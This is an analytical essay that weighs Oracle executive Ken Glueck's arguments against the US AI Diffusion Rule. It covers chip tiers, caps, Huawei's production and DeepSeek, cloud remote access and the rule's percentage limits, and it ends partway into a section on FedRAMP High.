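# Ken Glueck's case against the AI Diffusion Rule

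## What the rule did and what Glueck published against it

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States regulation that the Biden administration published in January 2025, five days before leaving office. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and would have capped how many most countries could receive. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of Oracle, the American database and cloud computing company, attacked the rule in three posts on Oracle's blog, arguing that it would give China much of the world market for chips and cloud computing. Oracle rents out AI chips from data centres in many countries, so the rule would have governed its own business. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration began to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, according to an update to the law firm Morrison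 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). No company ever had to obey the rule, so nobody can test Glueck's predictions, or those of the rule's supporters, by looking at its effects.

### The chip controls before 2025

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular good to a particular buyer abroad. For chips, American companies apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. BIS announces in advance how it will treat each kind of application. Applicants can expect approval under a "presumption of approval", unless something is wrong, and refusal under a "presumption of denial".

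The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which gamers bought long before AI companies did. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, and training a large AI model takes an enormous number of them. Developers link thousands of GPUs into a cluster and run it for months.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the rule, recounts the export controls that preceded it. In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to send advanced chips, and the machines that make them, to China because it feared that China's military and intelligence services would use AI for weapons design, faster battlefield decisions and surveillance. A year later it extended the controls to other countries of concern and to any company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, wherever that company took delivery.

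Buyers in much of the rest of the world still needed no licence, and BIS said Chinese companies had used subsidiaries there to get chips. Since October 2023 these subsidiaries had needed a licence, as their parents did, but that helped only if the seller recognised that the buyer was Chinese-owned. A worldwide licence requirement would let BIS itself check the buyer.

### How the rule counted chips

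BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's advertised speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of those operations. Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training large models at the time, performs 1,978.9 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,978.9 × 8 ≈ 15,831 TPP

The H100 performs 16-bit operations half as fast as 8-bit ones, so the product is the same. In *America Last*, his post on the final rule, Glueck (2025) called TPP a term "made up out of thin air", but BIS had used it since October 2023 to decide which chips to control. The new worldwide requirement applied to chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and to some with a lower TPP but high performance density. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold.

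The limits below are in TPP, with the number of H100s each would have allowed. These counts match the rounded figures the White House gave in its announcement (1,700, 50,000, 100,000 and 320,000 "advanced GPUs").

| Limit | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per customer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Country cap after an agreement with Washington | up to 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 |
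| National validated end user, per country, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per country, end of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 269,900 |
| National validated end user, per country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

Because the limits were in TPP, a newer chip with twice the H100's performance would have used them up twice as fast.

### Who could buy what

The rule required a licence for every destination but made exceptions for most ordinary trade. How much trade the exceptions covered depended on the buyer's country. Lawyers and commentators soon sorted the countries into three tiers. The tier depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where the chips were going, so a Chinese company's data centre in Germany was not treated as German.

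Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand, and in Europe the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland. Companies from these countries could buy any quantity of chips there without a licence. They did have to sign a one-time certificate, although the White House said that "no restrictions" applied to these sales. In it they promised, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies from outside Tier 1 and not to rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. If a buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the seller also had to send the certificate to BIS.

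Tier 3 was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Here the rule kept the existing presumption of denial.

All other countries were in Tier 2, including India, Brazil, Mexico, Israel, Singapore, Poland and the Gulf states. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) attributes their placement to Washington's view that they had not yet adopted controls on chips and computing power like those of Tier 1, rather than to how friendly they were with the United States. Buyers in Tier 2 could still get chips in several ways.

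The simplest exception was for low processing performance (LPP). A customer could receive chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The limit applied to everything the customer's corporate group received from all suppliers combined, and the chips had to come directly from the exporter rather than through a distributor. The customer certified that it was within the limit, and the exporter sent BIS a copy of the certification. BIS considered the quantity far too small to train a frontier model, one of the most advanced of its time. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders fell within the limit, many of them from universities and hospitals.

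For larger orders, the seller could apply for an ordinary licence, which was subject to the country cap. BIS would normally approve applications until the chips licensed to that country since the start of 2025 reached 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s, and would then refuse them. India and Iceland had the same cap, which had to last until the end of 2027. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances about protecting the technology could have its cap raised to as much as double.

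A company could also seek approval as a "validated end user". AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, contains the detailed terms. Universal validated end user (UVEU) status was open to companies from Tier 1 countries, in practice often the hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle). One approval would let a company build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3 without a licence for each shipment. In return, it had to meet US government security standards, notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site, and stay within limits on the percentage of its computing power it placed abroad.

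A company from a Tier 2 country could apply for the national version, NVEU status, one country at a time. Its allowance rose every quarter until 2027, when it reached about 320,000 H100 equivalents in each approved country. BIS set these allowances by estimating how large a cluster the most advanced models would need and then staying roughly twelve months behind. One passage of the rule lets BIS seek assurances from the host government before approving a company, and another makes an arrangement between the U.S. and host governments a condition of approval.

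The country cap covered only chips sold under ordinary licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) confirms that small orders and the allowances of NVEUs did not count against it. Two approved national companies in one country could together have run 640,000 H100 equivalents in 2027, nearly thirteen times the basic cap, not counting the data centres of American cloud companies. A Tier 2 country could have computing power on that scale, but only if it was run by companies that BIS had vetted and could inspect.

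Two further exceptions covered trade that BIS was not concerned about. Chip makers could move chips between factories and warehouses without using up anyone's allowance, and exporters could ship chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, to any country outside Tier 3 without a licence.

### The control on model weights

The rule also covered some trained AI models. A model consists of numbers called weights, and whoever copies the weights has the model. BIS required a licence to export the weights of any closed model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, if training had taken 10^26 or more operations. By default, it would refuse licences for end users from outside Tier 1. Companies from Tier 1 could still store their weights in Tier 2 countries if the facility met the security rules. The licence requirement also applied to models trained abroad on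 chips made with American technology.

BIS did not restrict open models, meaning those whose weights the developer publishes. It knew of none above the threshold at the time, and it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for now. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, because there would be little reason to steal it. Foreign customers could keep using even the most advanced closed models over the internet, because the control applied only to where the weights were kept.

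### What the administration wanted

The administration had two aims that were in tension. It wanted to keep frontier computing away from China and other adversaries, which meant watching where large clusters went. It also wanted American technology to spread and, in the words of the White House announcement, to ensure "that the world's AI runs on American rails". Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in his statement for the Bureau of Industry and Security that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries while helping American AI spread around the world.

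Under the rule's tiers and caps, buyers who accepted American security conditions could get many more chips than those who did not, though the latter could still get enough for anything short of frontier AI. The plan depended on American chips being good enough, and alternatives scarce enough, that foreign governments and companies would accept the conditions rather than buy elsewhere.

Glueck shared more of the rule's aims than his tone suggests. He wanted American technology everywhere, and he accepted controls to keep the latest GPUs from China. He objected to doing that by restricting sales to the rest of the world.

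### The three posts

Glueck (2024) published the first post, *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, on 19 December 2024, when the rule was still a leaked draft. He argued that the United States would keep its lead by selling AI infrastructure to as many countries as possible. If it rationed sales, he argued, Chinese suppliers would fill the gap and the lead would be lost. He compared the draft to the Clipper Chip, the Clinton administration's abandoned plan for encryption that the government could unlock.

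Glueck (2025) returned to the draft rule on 5 January 2025 in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, where he argued that it regulated nearly all commercial cloud computing to reach a few dangerous uses. He agreed that the government must control two uses outside the United States: AI that speeds up the development of weapons of mass destruction, and the development of frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence. He proposed rules aimed at those and other high-risk uses, and at a restricted set of users with very large numbers of GPUs.

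BIS announced the final rule eight days later and published it on 15 January. The draft had circulated only as a leak, so most of what can be said about the changes rests on Glueck's descriptions of it:

- The favoured list fell from 20 countries to 18. Poland and Switzerland dropped out, and Glueck could find no explanation.
- The text shrank from more than 200 pages to 168, and the title lost its opening words, "Export Control".
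- The draft would have taken effect 60 days after publication. The final rule gave companies 120 days, until 15 May 2025, and put off some of the security requirements for data centres until January 2026.
- Glueck described the small-order exception in the draft as subject to country-wide caps so low that it was "essentially a null set". In the final rule the limit applied to each customer, and the orders did not count against the country cap.
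- He also wrote that the draft imposed certification and half-yearly reports on the 20 favoured countries. The final rule asked ordinary buyers in Tier 1 for the one-time certificate and kept half-yearly reports for validated end users.

It is hard to tell whether BIS revised the last two points or Glueck misread the draft. Either way, his complaint about small orders does not apply to the published rule. BIS kept much else from the draft, including the worldwide licence requirement, the favoured list, the country caps, the UVEU programme and the exemption for open models.

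*America Last* followed on 4 February 2025, two weeks after Donald Trump took office. In it Glueck argued that the final rule was an unworkable scheme for dividing up the world's chip market, not an export control. He thought BIS had made the substance worse between the two versions. His detailed objections were now to the UVEU programme, the part that most directly affected companies like Oracle, and he did not discuss the small-order exception or the allowances for national companies. He asked the new administration to withdraw the whole rule and start again with a proposal that industry could comment on before anything took effect.

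## Would buyers turn to Chinese suppliers?

Glueck's main argument is about what buyers outside the favoured countries would do once they could not get enough American chips. He never set it out step by step, but his three posts together contain five claims:

1. Countries that cannot get American chips will buy AI computing anyway. Major economies, Glueck wrote, "are not going to sit out the AI revolution".
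2. Chinese companies can supply it. He named Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, and expected Beijing to subsidise their prices.
3. Chinese chips are worse, but a buyer can make up the difference by using more of them.
4. An early share of the market lasts. In his telling, Huawei won the whole of Africa's telecoms business with cheap, subsidised equipment, and AI would go the same way.
5. Caps on American chips therefore hand the market to China.

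Few people disputed that demand would continue, but the caps would have affected only some of it. Small orders needed no licence, and a country could import about 50,000 H100 equivalents under the basic cap. The argument therefore applies mainly to buyers of large clusters.

Microsoft made a broader version of this argument in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, a blog post written after the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The company wrote that customers in Tier 2 countries had begun to worry about whether they could buy enough computing power in future. Such customers might change supplier long before reaching any cap. Microsoft called the rule a "gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector" and drew a comparison with China's rise in 5G. It wanted to drop the caps and keep the security standards.

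Nvidia also objected to the rule, saying it would weaken America's global competitiveness, but did not mention in its statement that buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers. Both companies, like Oracle, sell to the countries concerned, which gave them a reason to oppose the caps and a close view of what customers were asking for.

In his second post, Glueck claimed that the rule shrank the world chip market open to American companies by 80 percent, to China's benefit. His only support is a footnote linking to a *Wall Street Journal* article, and he shows no calculation. The figure may come from his third post, where he counted 143 of about 185 countries, or close to 80 percent, in Tier 2. But countries do not buy equal numbers of chips. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) found that most existing and planned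 AI data centre capacity was in Tier 1, mainly in the United States. They expected the rule to hurt Nvidia but thought that total chip shipments might not fall much, because American cloud companies would build the data centres instead, at home or abroad. American firms could have lost 80 percent of their market only if they also lost many sales that the rule did not restrict.

### Mario's Law

"Mario's Law" is Glueck's name for the idea that more chips can replace better ones. He named it after the Super Mario games because GPUs began as gaming hardware. The chips in a cluster work in parallel, so adding more increases the cluster's total speed.

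Suppose a country wants the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, roughly its basic cap, and can get only chips with a third of the H100's performance:

50,000 × 15,831 TPP ≈ 792 million TPP

792 million ÷ 5,277 TPP per chip ≈ 150,000 chips

If each of the weaker chips draws as much power as an H100, the electricity needed also triples. The network has to connect 150,000 chips instead of 50,000, and chips in a bigger network spend more time waiting for data from each other. If this waiting wastes a tenth of the performance, the buyer needs about 167,000 chips.

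Huawei has built a system on this principle. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. The obvious comparison is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips from Blackwell, the generation after the H100. The chip speeds below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and the power and rack figures for Huawei's system come from heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*.

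| | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 72 | 384 |
| Speed per chip (trillion 16-bit operations per second) | 2,500 | 780 |
| Total speed | 180,000 | 299,500 |
| Racks | 1 | 16, four of them for network switches |
| Power | a little over 140 kW | about 560 kW |

Huawei's system has five times as many chips, each about a third as fast, so it is considerably faster overall. It uses more than twice as much electricity for the same amount of computing, which a buyer with cheap power might accept. SemiAnalysis judged the whole system arguably a generation ahead of what Nvidia and AMD were selling. So Glueck was right that weaker chips can be good enough.

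Under Mario's Law, a buyer could make do with weaker chips, but a Chinese supplier would have to make three times as many, and China was short of manufacturing capacity. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million of its own. The 150,000 chips in the example, which would match just one country's basic cap, would have taken nearly a fifth of Huawei's output that year. According to SemiAnalysis, that output would have been much lower if Huawei had not obtained more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in violation of export controls.

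The law also applies to weaker American chips. The new worldwide licence requirement did not cover Nvidia's H20, which the company designed to stay below the American limits. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded when the rule came out, Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to the research institute RAND, expected developing countries to buy H20s if they did not want to apply for licences. If more chips can make up for weaker ones, a country that reached its cap on H100s could keep adding computing power by buying H20s.

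### The supporters' reply

A senior White House official defending the rule estimated that American AI models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies*. The official gave the estimate to show how fragile the lead was. Because it compares models rather than chips, it has little bearing on whether Huawei could fill a chip order from Brazil.

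Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, gave the more relevant reply in a podcast, Frazier, Heim and colleagues (2025), *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule*. He said Huawei's best available chip was at least four years behind Nvidia's and had worse software, and that China could not make enough of them to export in quantity. In a database of about 800 AI models, he found that two of the roughly 250 with known hardware had used Huawei's Ascend chips. A colleague had searched worldwide for data centres running Chinese chips and had not found many. Goodrich said on ChinaTalk that nobody had found a data centre outside China running Chinese chips equivalent to 10,000 to 20,000 H100s, and that Chinese chipmakers were struggling to fill orders from Baidu and Tencent at home.

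Some analysts who did not support the rule came to the same view. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, raised concerns about damage to allies but concluded that Huawei could not replace Nvidia "in the short term". Patel and colleagues described the rule as effectively "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, but they still called the argument that Huawei would gain influence overseas "incorrect".

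The lack of Chinese data centres abroad is weaker evidence than the production figures. Most buyers could still get all the Nvidia chips they could pay for and had no reason to try Huawei, so their choices do not show what they would have done under a cap. Heim said on ChinaTalk that the most likely way for the policy to fail was to assume that because Chinese exports were no threat in 2025, they would not become one later. He wanted somebody to check every year.

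Goodrich also answered the comparison with telecoms. He agreed that Chinese phones and cloud services had spread through the developing world, but said that AI chips need very advanced factories and memory, which American export controls kept from China. He called the whole policy a "house of cards" that would fall if the controls on chipmaking equipment failed. Glueck supported those controls too.

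Another difficulty with the comparison is that if early market share lasts, it protects Nvidia in AI. Developers around the world write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's software, and would have to rewrite them to move to Huawei's. Goodrich doubted that a state-backed AI company in, for example, Thailand could do that. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, speaking with Heim, compared chips to critical minerals, saying that Western governments had complained for eight or nine years about depending on China for those but had done little to pay for alternatives. She did think that the rule would damage trust in American technology more widely, which could matter even if no buyer switched chips.

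### DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a few days after BIS published the rule. R1 performed about as well as o1, OpenAI's model that reasons at length before answering, and took far less computing power to make. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* recounts that this encouraged people who thought the chip controls were based on a mistaken belief that a company needs large amounts of the best hardware to compete at the frontier.

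Glueck said that R1 illustrated Mario's Law, since early reports described a current model trained on lower-performance GPUs. But Mario's Law is about using more chips, and DeepSeek had found a way to need fewer. Egan cited figures of about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, which are American designs, and $6 million for V3, DeepSeek's previous model. R1 shows that a Chinese company could do a great deal with limited Nvidia hardware, but not that Huawei could equip a data centre in Riyadh.

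Supporters of controls read DeepSeek's progress differently. Just before R1 came out, Heim said that V3's efficiency might be in line with the existing trend and that companies with more chips could use the same tricks. Models that reason at length also need more computing power per answer, so a shortage of chips limits how many people a company can serve.

Glueck partly agreed with them. In the same post he called DeepSeek "far more evolutionary than revolutionary" and suspected that there was more behind its success than the Chinese had advertised. He also saw no sign that the United States had lost its lead. R1 is therefore weak support for his claim that foreign buyers had a Chinese alternative ready.

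DeepSeek's later experience with Huawei's chips is better evidence on that claim. When DeepSeek tried to train its next model, R2, on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still could not complete a training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Chinese chips have made more progress in running finished models, which is easier than training them. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used in training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

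### Chinese chips in late 2026

Huawei's production has grown quickly since Glueck wrote. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly double the year before, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Because Nvidia's chips are much faster, the gap in computing power is far wider, at 880,000 H100 equivalents against 23 million. Somala and Bye (2026) put the difference at roughly 25 times in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* If Huawei exported every chip it made that year, it would fill the basic caps of about 17 countries.

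The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Chinese firms stockpiled foreign memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million Huawei Ascend chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China, and half of the 1.5 million use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

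After that, the supporters' reply gets weaker. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but Huawei could win foreign customers without matching Nvidia if it made more chips than Chinese companies bought.

In 2026 there was little sign of a surplus. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images of cooling equipment that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia runs about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together these equal about 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The site is an example of Mario's Law and one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.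 Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a Tier 2 country that had an agreement with Washington could have imported more computing power than the Huawei site has by the end of 2027 under ordinary licences alone.

Chinese companies were still trying to buy American chips. The Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to them between December 2025 and May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), which reports figures from a House committee. Tencent accounted for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, both of which Glueck had said would supply the rest of the world. They may yet do so with American hardware. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) warned that large sales of Nvidia's H200 would enable China to build data centres abroad that compete with American ones.

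Huawei has also begun to compete for foreign governments' business. In September 2026 Malaysia was considering Huawei's Ascend 910C chip for a state AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) but had not announced a decision, according to Wang (2026) in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*. If Malaysia chose Huawei, it would be the first government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Сизов (2026) in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*, a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg report. Huawei was also bidding for a government data centre in Egypt, and the Trump administration was working on a rival offer.

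These bids partly support Glueck by showing that Chinese suppliers can attract foreign buyers even while Huawei is short of chips at home. But they do not show that caps would drive buyers to China, because Washington had stopped enforcing the rule more than a year earlier and Malaysia wanted the project to give it more control over national data. The project is also small. If Malaysia spent the whole budget on chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a newer Ascend model, it would get about 25,000, equivalent to some 19,000 H100s. That is less than half of what the basic cap would have let it buy from Nvidia.

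### Chinese models

Glueck expected foreign customers to adopt a complete Chinese package, with models like DeepSeek's running on Chinese clouds. But anyone can download an open model and run it on Nvidia chips, so a company in Brazil could use DeepSeek without buying anything from Huawei. A cap on American chips would not be the reason it used DeepSeek.

China is much closer to the United States in models than in chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag in models at up to nine months, within the range the White House official gave in January 2025. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Chinese open models therefore have a much better chance abroad than Chinese chips. The models and chips could become linked if developers design their models to run best on Chinese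 hardware. Hugging Face thinks the growing use of efficient open models could help move the centre of AI development towards China.

The rule did not limit Chinese open models, and Glueck thought its treatment of American ones was absurd. He wrote that BIS would control a closed model to keep it from adversaries, but would not restrict who had the identical model if the developer released it openly. He added that adversaries could build their own models or do harm with less advanced ones. He also cited a RAND study which found that the models of the time gave no meaningful help to someone planning a large biological attack, though he accepted that later models might.

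The exemption exists partly because anyone can copy a model's weights once they are published and no government can recall them, so an export licence would have nothing left to protect. American export rules also generally do not cover published technology, as the National Law Review explains. Neither reason fully answers Glueck's objection, which concerns the time before publication, when a developer with a dangerous model could have escaped the control by releasing the model to everyone. BIS had judged that risk worth taking for the time being.

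BIS did address the inconsistency by exempting closed models weaker than the best open one. The starting threshold was about twice the computation Meta had used to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a leading open model. Patel and colleagues explain that if a developer released a stronger open model trained with, say, 3 × 10^26 operations, that number would become the new threshold, and closed models below it would need no licence. A powerful open model from a Chinese company would therefore have raised the threshold for American closed models too. However, a company that built on an open model by adding more than a quarter of the original training computation could find its version controlled.

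## Did the rule regulate too much, and could companies comply?

Glueck also argued that most of the chips the rule controlled posed no danger. He wrote that companies mostly use AI as one feature of a larger service, such as money-laundering detection at banks, health systems, or finance and personnel software with built-in AI agents. He described the GPUs behind such services as "on rails", meaning they are tied to one system and nobody can divert them or combine them for another purpose. In a cloud data centre, he argued, the American provider owns and runs the chips and knows where they are. He added that sites big enough to train frontier models draw so much power that they are hard to hide.

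Glueck thought BIS could therefore have left ordinary cloud computing alone and controlled only the few dangerous uses and the very large users he had named.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members earn more than 99 percent of the American chip industry's revenue, made the same complaint in its comments to BIS, writing that the rule covered mainstream products, including consumer ones, "regardless of use case or cluster size". That overstates the rule's reach, because it had exceptions for small orders and gaming cards. But even IAPS, a research institute that hoped for a strong successor to the rule, warned in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* that overly broad or complex regulations can stifle legitimate trade.

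The exceptions also did little for cloud companies. The small-order limit of about 1,700 H100s a year applied to a whole corporate group. A Brazilian hospital that bought 300 H100s would have needed no licence. If Oracle had bought the chips and rented them to the hospital, they would have counted towards a single limit for all of Oracle, which a company of that size would have used up almost at once. The same harmless work could therefore need BIS's approval just because an American cloud company owned the chips. This supports Glueck's argument better than most of what he wrote, but he never mentioned it.

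### Diversion and remote access

A Chinese developer can use controlled chips located abroad in two ways. Smugglers can bring the chips into China (diversion), or the developer can rent them over a network (remote access). Glueck deals well with diversion from American cloud companies but hardly addresses remote access.

An American cloud company earns money from every GPU it runs, so it would quickly notice if a few thousand went missing. But "on rails" is misleading, because a GPU is a general-purpose chip, and a provider that rents one to a bank today can rent it to somebody else tomorrow. The company running the chip controls how it is used, which is reassuring if that company is Oracle but much less so if it is an obscure reseller.

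The chips had been leaking through resellers. Patel and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that bad actors were re-exporting Nvidia GPUs to China from countries that needed no licence, and that Chinese clouds and marketplaces offered a meaningful number of H100s. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s with false shipping papers. The smugglers had bought the chips by posing as ordinary customers, rather than taking them from an American cloud company's data centre.

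A worldwide licence requirement would have made large purchases of this kind harder. As Patel and colleagues pointed out, smugglers could still have bought small lots under the exception, though they would have left more of a paper trail. Patel and colleagues also expected Huawei to catch the government unprepared again by buying through webs of shell companies. The rule therefore put heavy demands on the companies least likely to lose chips to diversion while leaving smugglers a way to buy them.

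An American company can have perfect custody of its chips and still rent them remotely to a Chinese developer. The House China Select Committee (2025) raised this problem in a letter to the commerce secretary on 2 January 2025, three days before Glueck's second post. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, wrote that China was getting round the controls through foreign subsidiaries and foreign cloud services. Their evidence was a news report that Chinese entities had used restricted GPUs through the clouds of Amazon and Microsoft, companies of the kind Glueck thought the government could trust.

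The two congressmen urged BIS to go ahead with the rule, though they acknowledged that "reasonable minds can differ" about its complexity. They wanted it to be stricter in some ways, and proposed denying advanced GPUs to any country that housed a Chinese military base and the weights of powerful closed models to any country that hosted Huawei's cloud infrastructure.

The rule restricted remote access less than one might think from the letter. Under the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a validated company could not train a frontier model for a customer from outside Tier 1 without permission. It could rent out chips for inference (running a finished model), and BIS said it would forbid this only if it also forbade it on computers in the United States. Patel and colleagues thought this was deliberate, so that if Chinese companies came to depend on American clouds,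 Washington could cut them off later.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, has since reportedly used about 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Malaysia. According to Patel and colleagues, 20,000 GB200s, which are Blackwell chips, would have filled a country's entire basic cap. So the company hosting ByteDance could not have imported 36,000 under ordinary licences unless Malaysia had first signed an agreement with Washington. A Malaysian company with national validated status could have hosted them, but it would have had to give BIS a list of its customers. ByteDance could then have run its models on the chips and trained smaller ones. The rule would have let BIS learn of the arrangement and limit it, but would not necessarily have stopped it. Washington addressed remote access in a separate rule in 2026.

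Glueck's remark about Mars is partly right. Analysts can find very large data centres in satellite images, as Epoch AI did with Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. But a picture of the cooling equipment does not show who is renting the chips or what they are training. Glueck seems to have accepted this, because he wanted the government to find out who controlled the largest installations and who their customers were. He did not explain how it could do so without requiring companies to report or apply for a licence.

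Glueck's targeted alternative has the same difficulty, because controls on named users and dangerous uses work only if the seller knows who the user is and what the chips are for. BIS had already run into this problem with the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Under a lighter rule, BIS could have asked for information about every large cluster without limiting their number. Neither Glueck's argument nor the evidence of smuggling counts against such a rule.

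### The percentage limits

Glueck spent much of his third post on the limits for UVEUs, the companies with universal approval to build data centres abroad. He called these limits the "50/25/7 percent" rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted all the controlled chips that a company and its parents and subsidiaries owned, and then limited where they could be. For an American company with chips equal to 1,000,000 H100s, the limits would have been:

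| Location | Share of the company's total | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | at least 50% | at least 500,000 |
| All Tier 2 countries together | at most 25% | at most 250,000 |
| Any one Tier 2 country | at most 7% | at most 70,000 |

Glueck divided 25 by 7, got 3.57, and concluded that the rule "effectively shrinks 143 countries down to three and a half". The division is correct, but the conclusion does not follow. This company would use up its quota in three and a half countries only if it put the maximum in each. It could put 70,000 H100 equivalents in each of three countries and 40,000 in a fourth, but it could also put 10,000 in each of 25 countries, or about 1,750 in each of the 143.

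A company might prefer a few big sites, since they are cheaper to run and large training jobs need them. But Glueck had written a month earlier that hundreds or thousands of commercial data centres around the world each held far too few GPUs to be a security concern. If most of the market is like that, the 7 percent limit would rarely have mattered except for the large clusters he agreed the government should watch.

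The limits also applied to each company separately. Together, five companies of this size could have put 350,000 H100 equivalents in Malaysia, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that none of that total would have counted against the country's cap of about 50,000.

Glueck also worried about the 18 Tier 1 allies. He was right that if the company used its full quota in Tier 2, it would have 250,000 H100 equivalents left for all of them. But buyers from those countries could order any number of chips for themselves.

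Glueck had a much better objection to using percentages at all. Suppose the company has put 70,000 H100 equivalents in Malaysia and then installs another 100,000 in Texas. Its total rises to 1,100,000, so it may now have 77,000 in Malaysia. Nothing about Malaysia has changed, and the chips in Texas have no bearing on whether the extra 7,000 there are a danger. He compared this to letting a company export more oranges because Americans were using more apples.

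To go from 70,000 to 80,000 in Malaysia, the company would need a total of about 1,143,000, so it would first have to install about 133,000 elsewhere. The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that the limits fixed how much an American company could add abroad unless it also built at home.

A smaller company with 200,000 H100 equivalents could have put only 14,000 of them in Malaysia, a fifth as many as the larger company, even if its data centre was just as secure. The Association thought the UVEU programme looked designed to create a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies.

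The percentages make more sense as industrial policy, since they are a natural way to keep most frontier computing in the United States and allied countries. But they don't set a maximum number of chips for any one place. To address that risk, the rule relied on its security standards and its ban on frontier training outside Tier 1, which would have applied whatever the percentages were.

Glueck was less careful about how BIS counted computing power. He complained that TPP, the rule's measure of it, was "not tethered to a specific kind of GPU", but only chips powerful enough to fall under the existing controls went into a company's total. He also took TPP for a new invention, when the new part was adding it up across a whole company to set a quota. A fairer complaint is that TPP relies on advertised speeds. Patel and colleagues found that an H100's top sustained speed on the central calculation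 in AI is more than 25 percent below Nvidia's figure.

### Did FedRAMP High mean American soil?

Glueck's most serious charge about compliance was that no data centre outside the United States could have met the rule's security standard, FedRAMP High. FedRAMP is the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for its agencies, and High is its strictest level, for the most sensitive unclassified data. Glueck cited one of the standard's requirements, SA-9(5), that data centres be in places under US jurisdiction, and concluded that the number of "global data centers" meeting FedRAMP High was zero.

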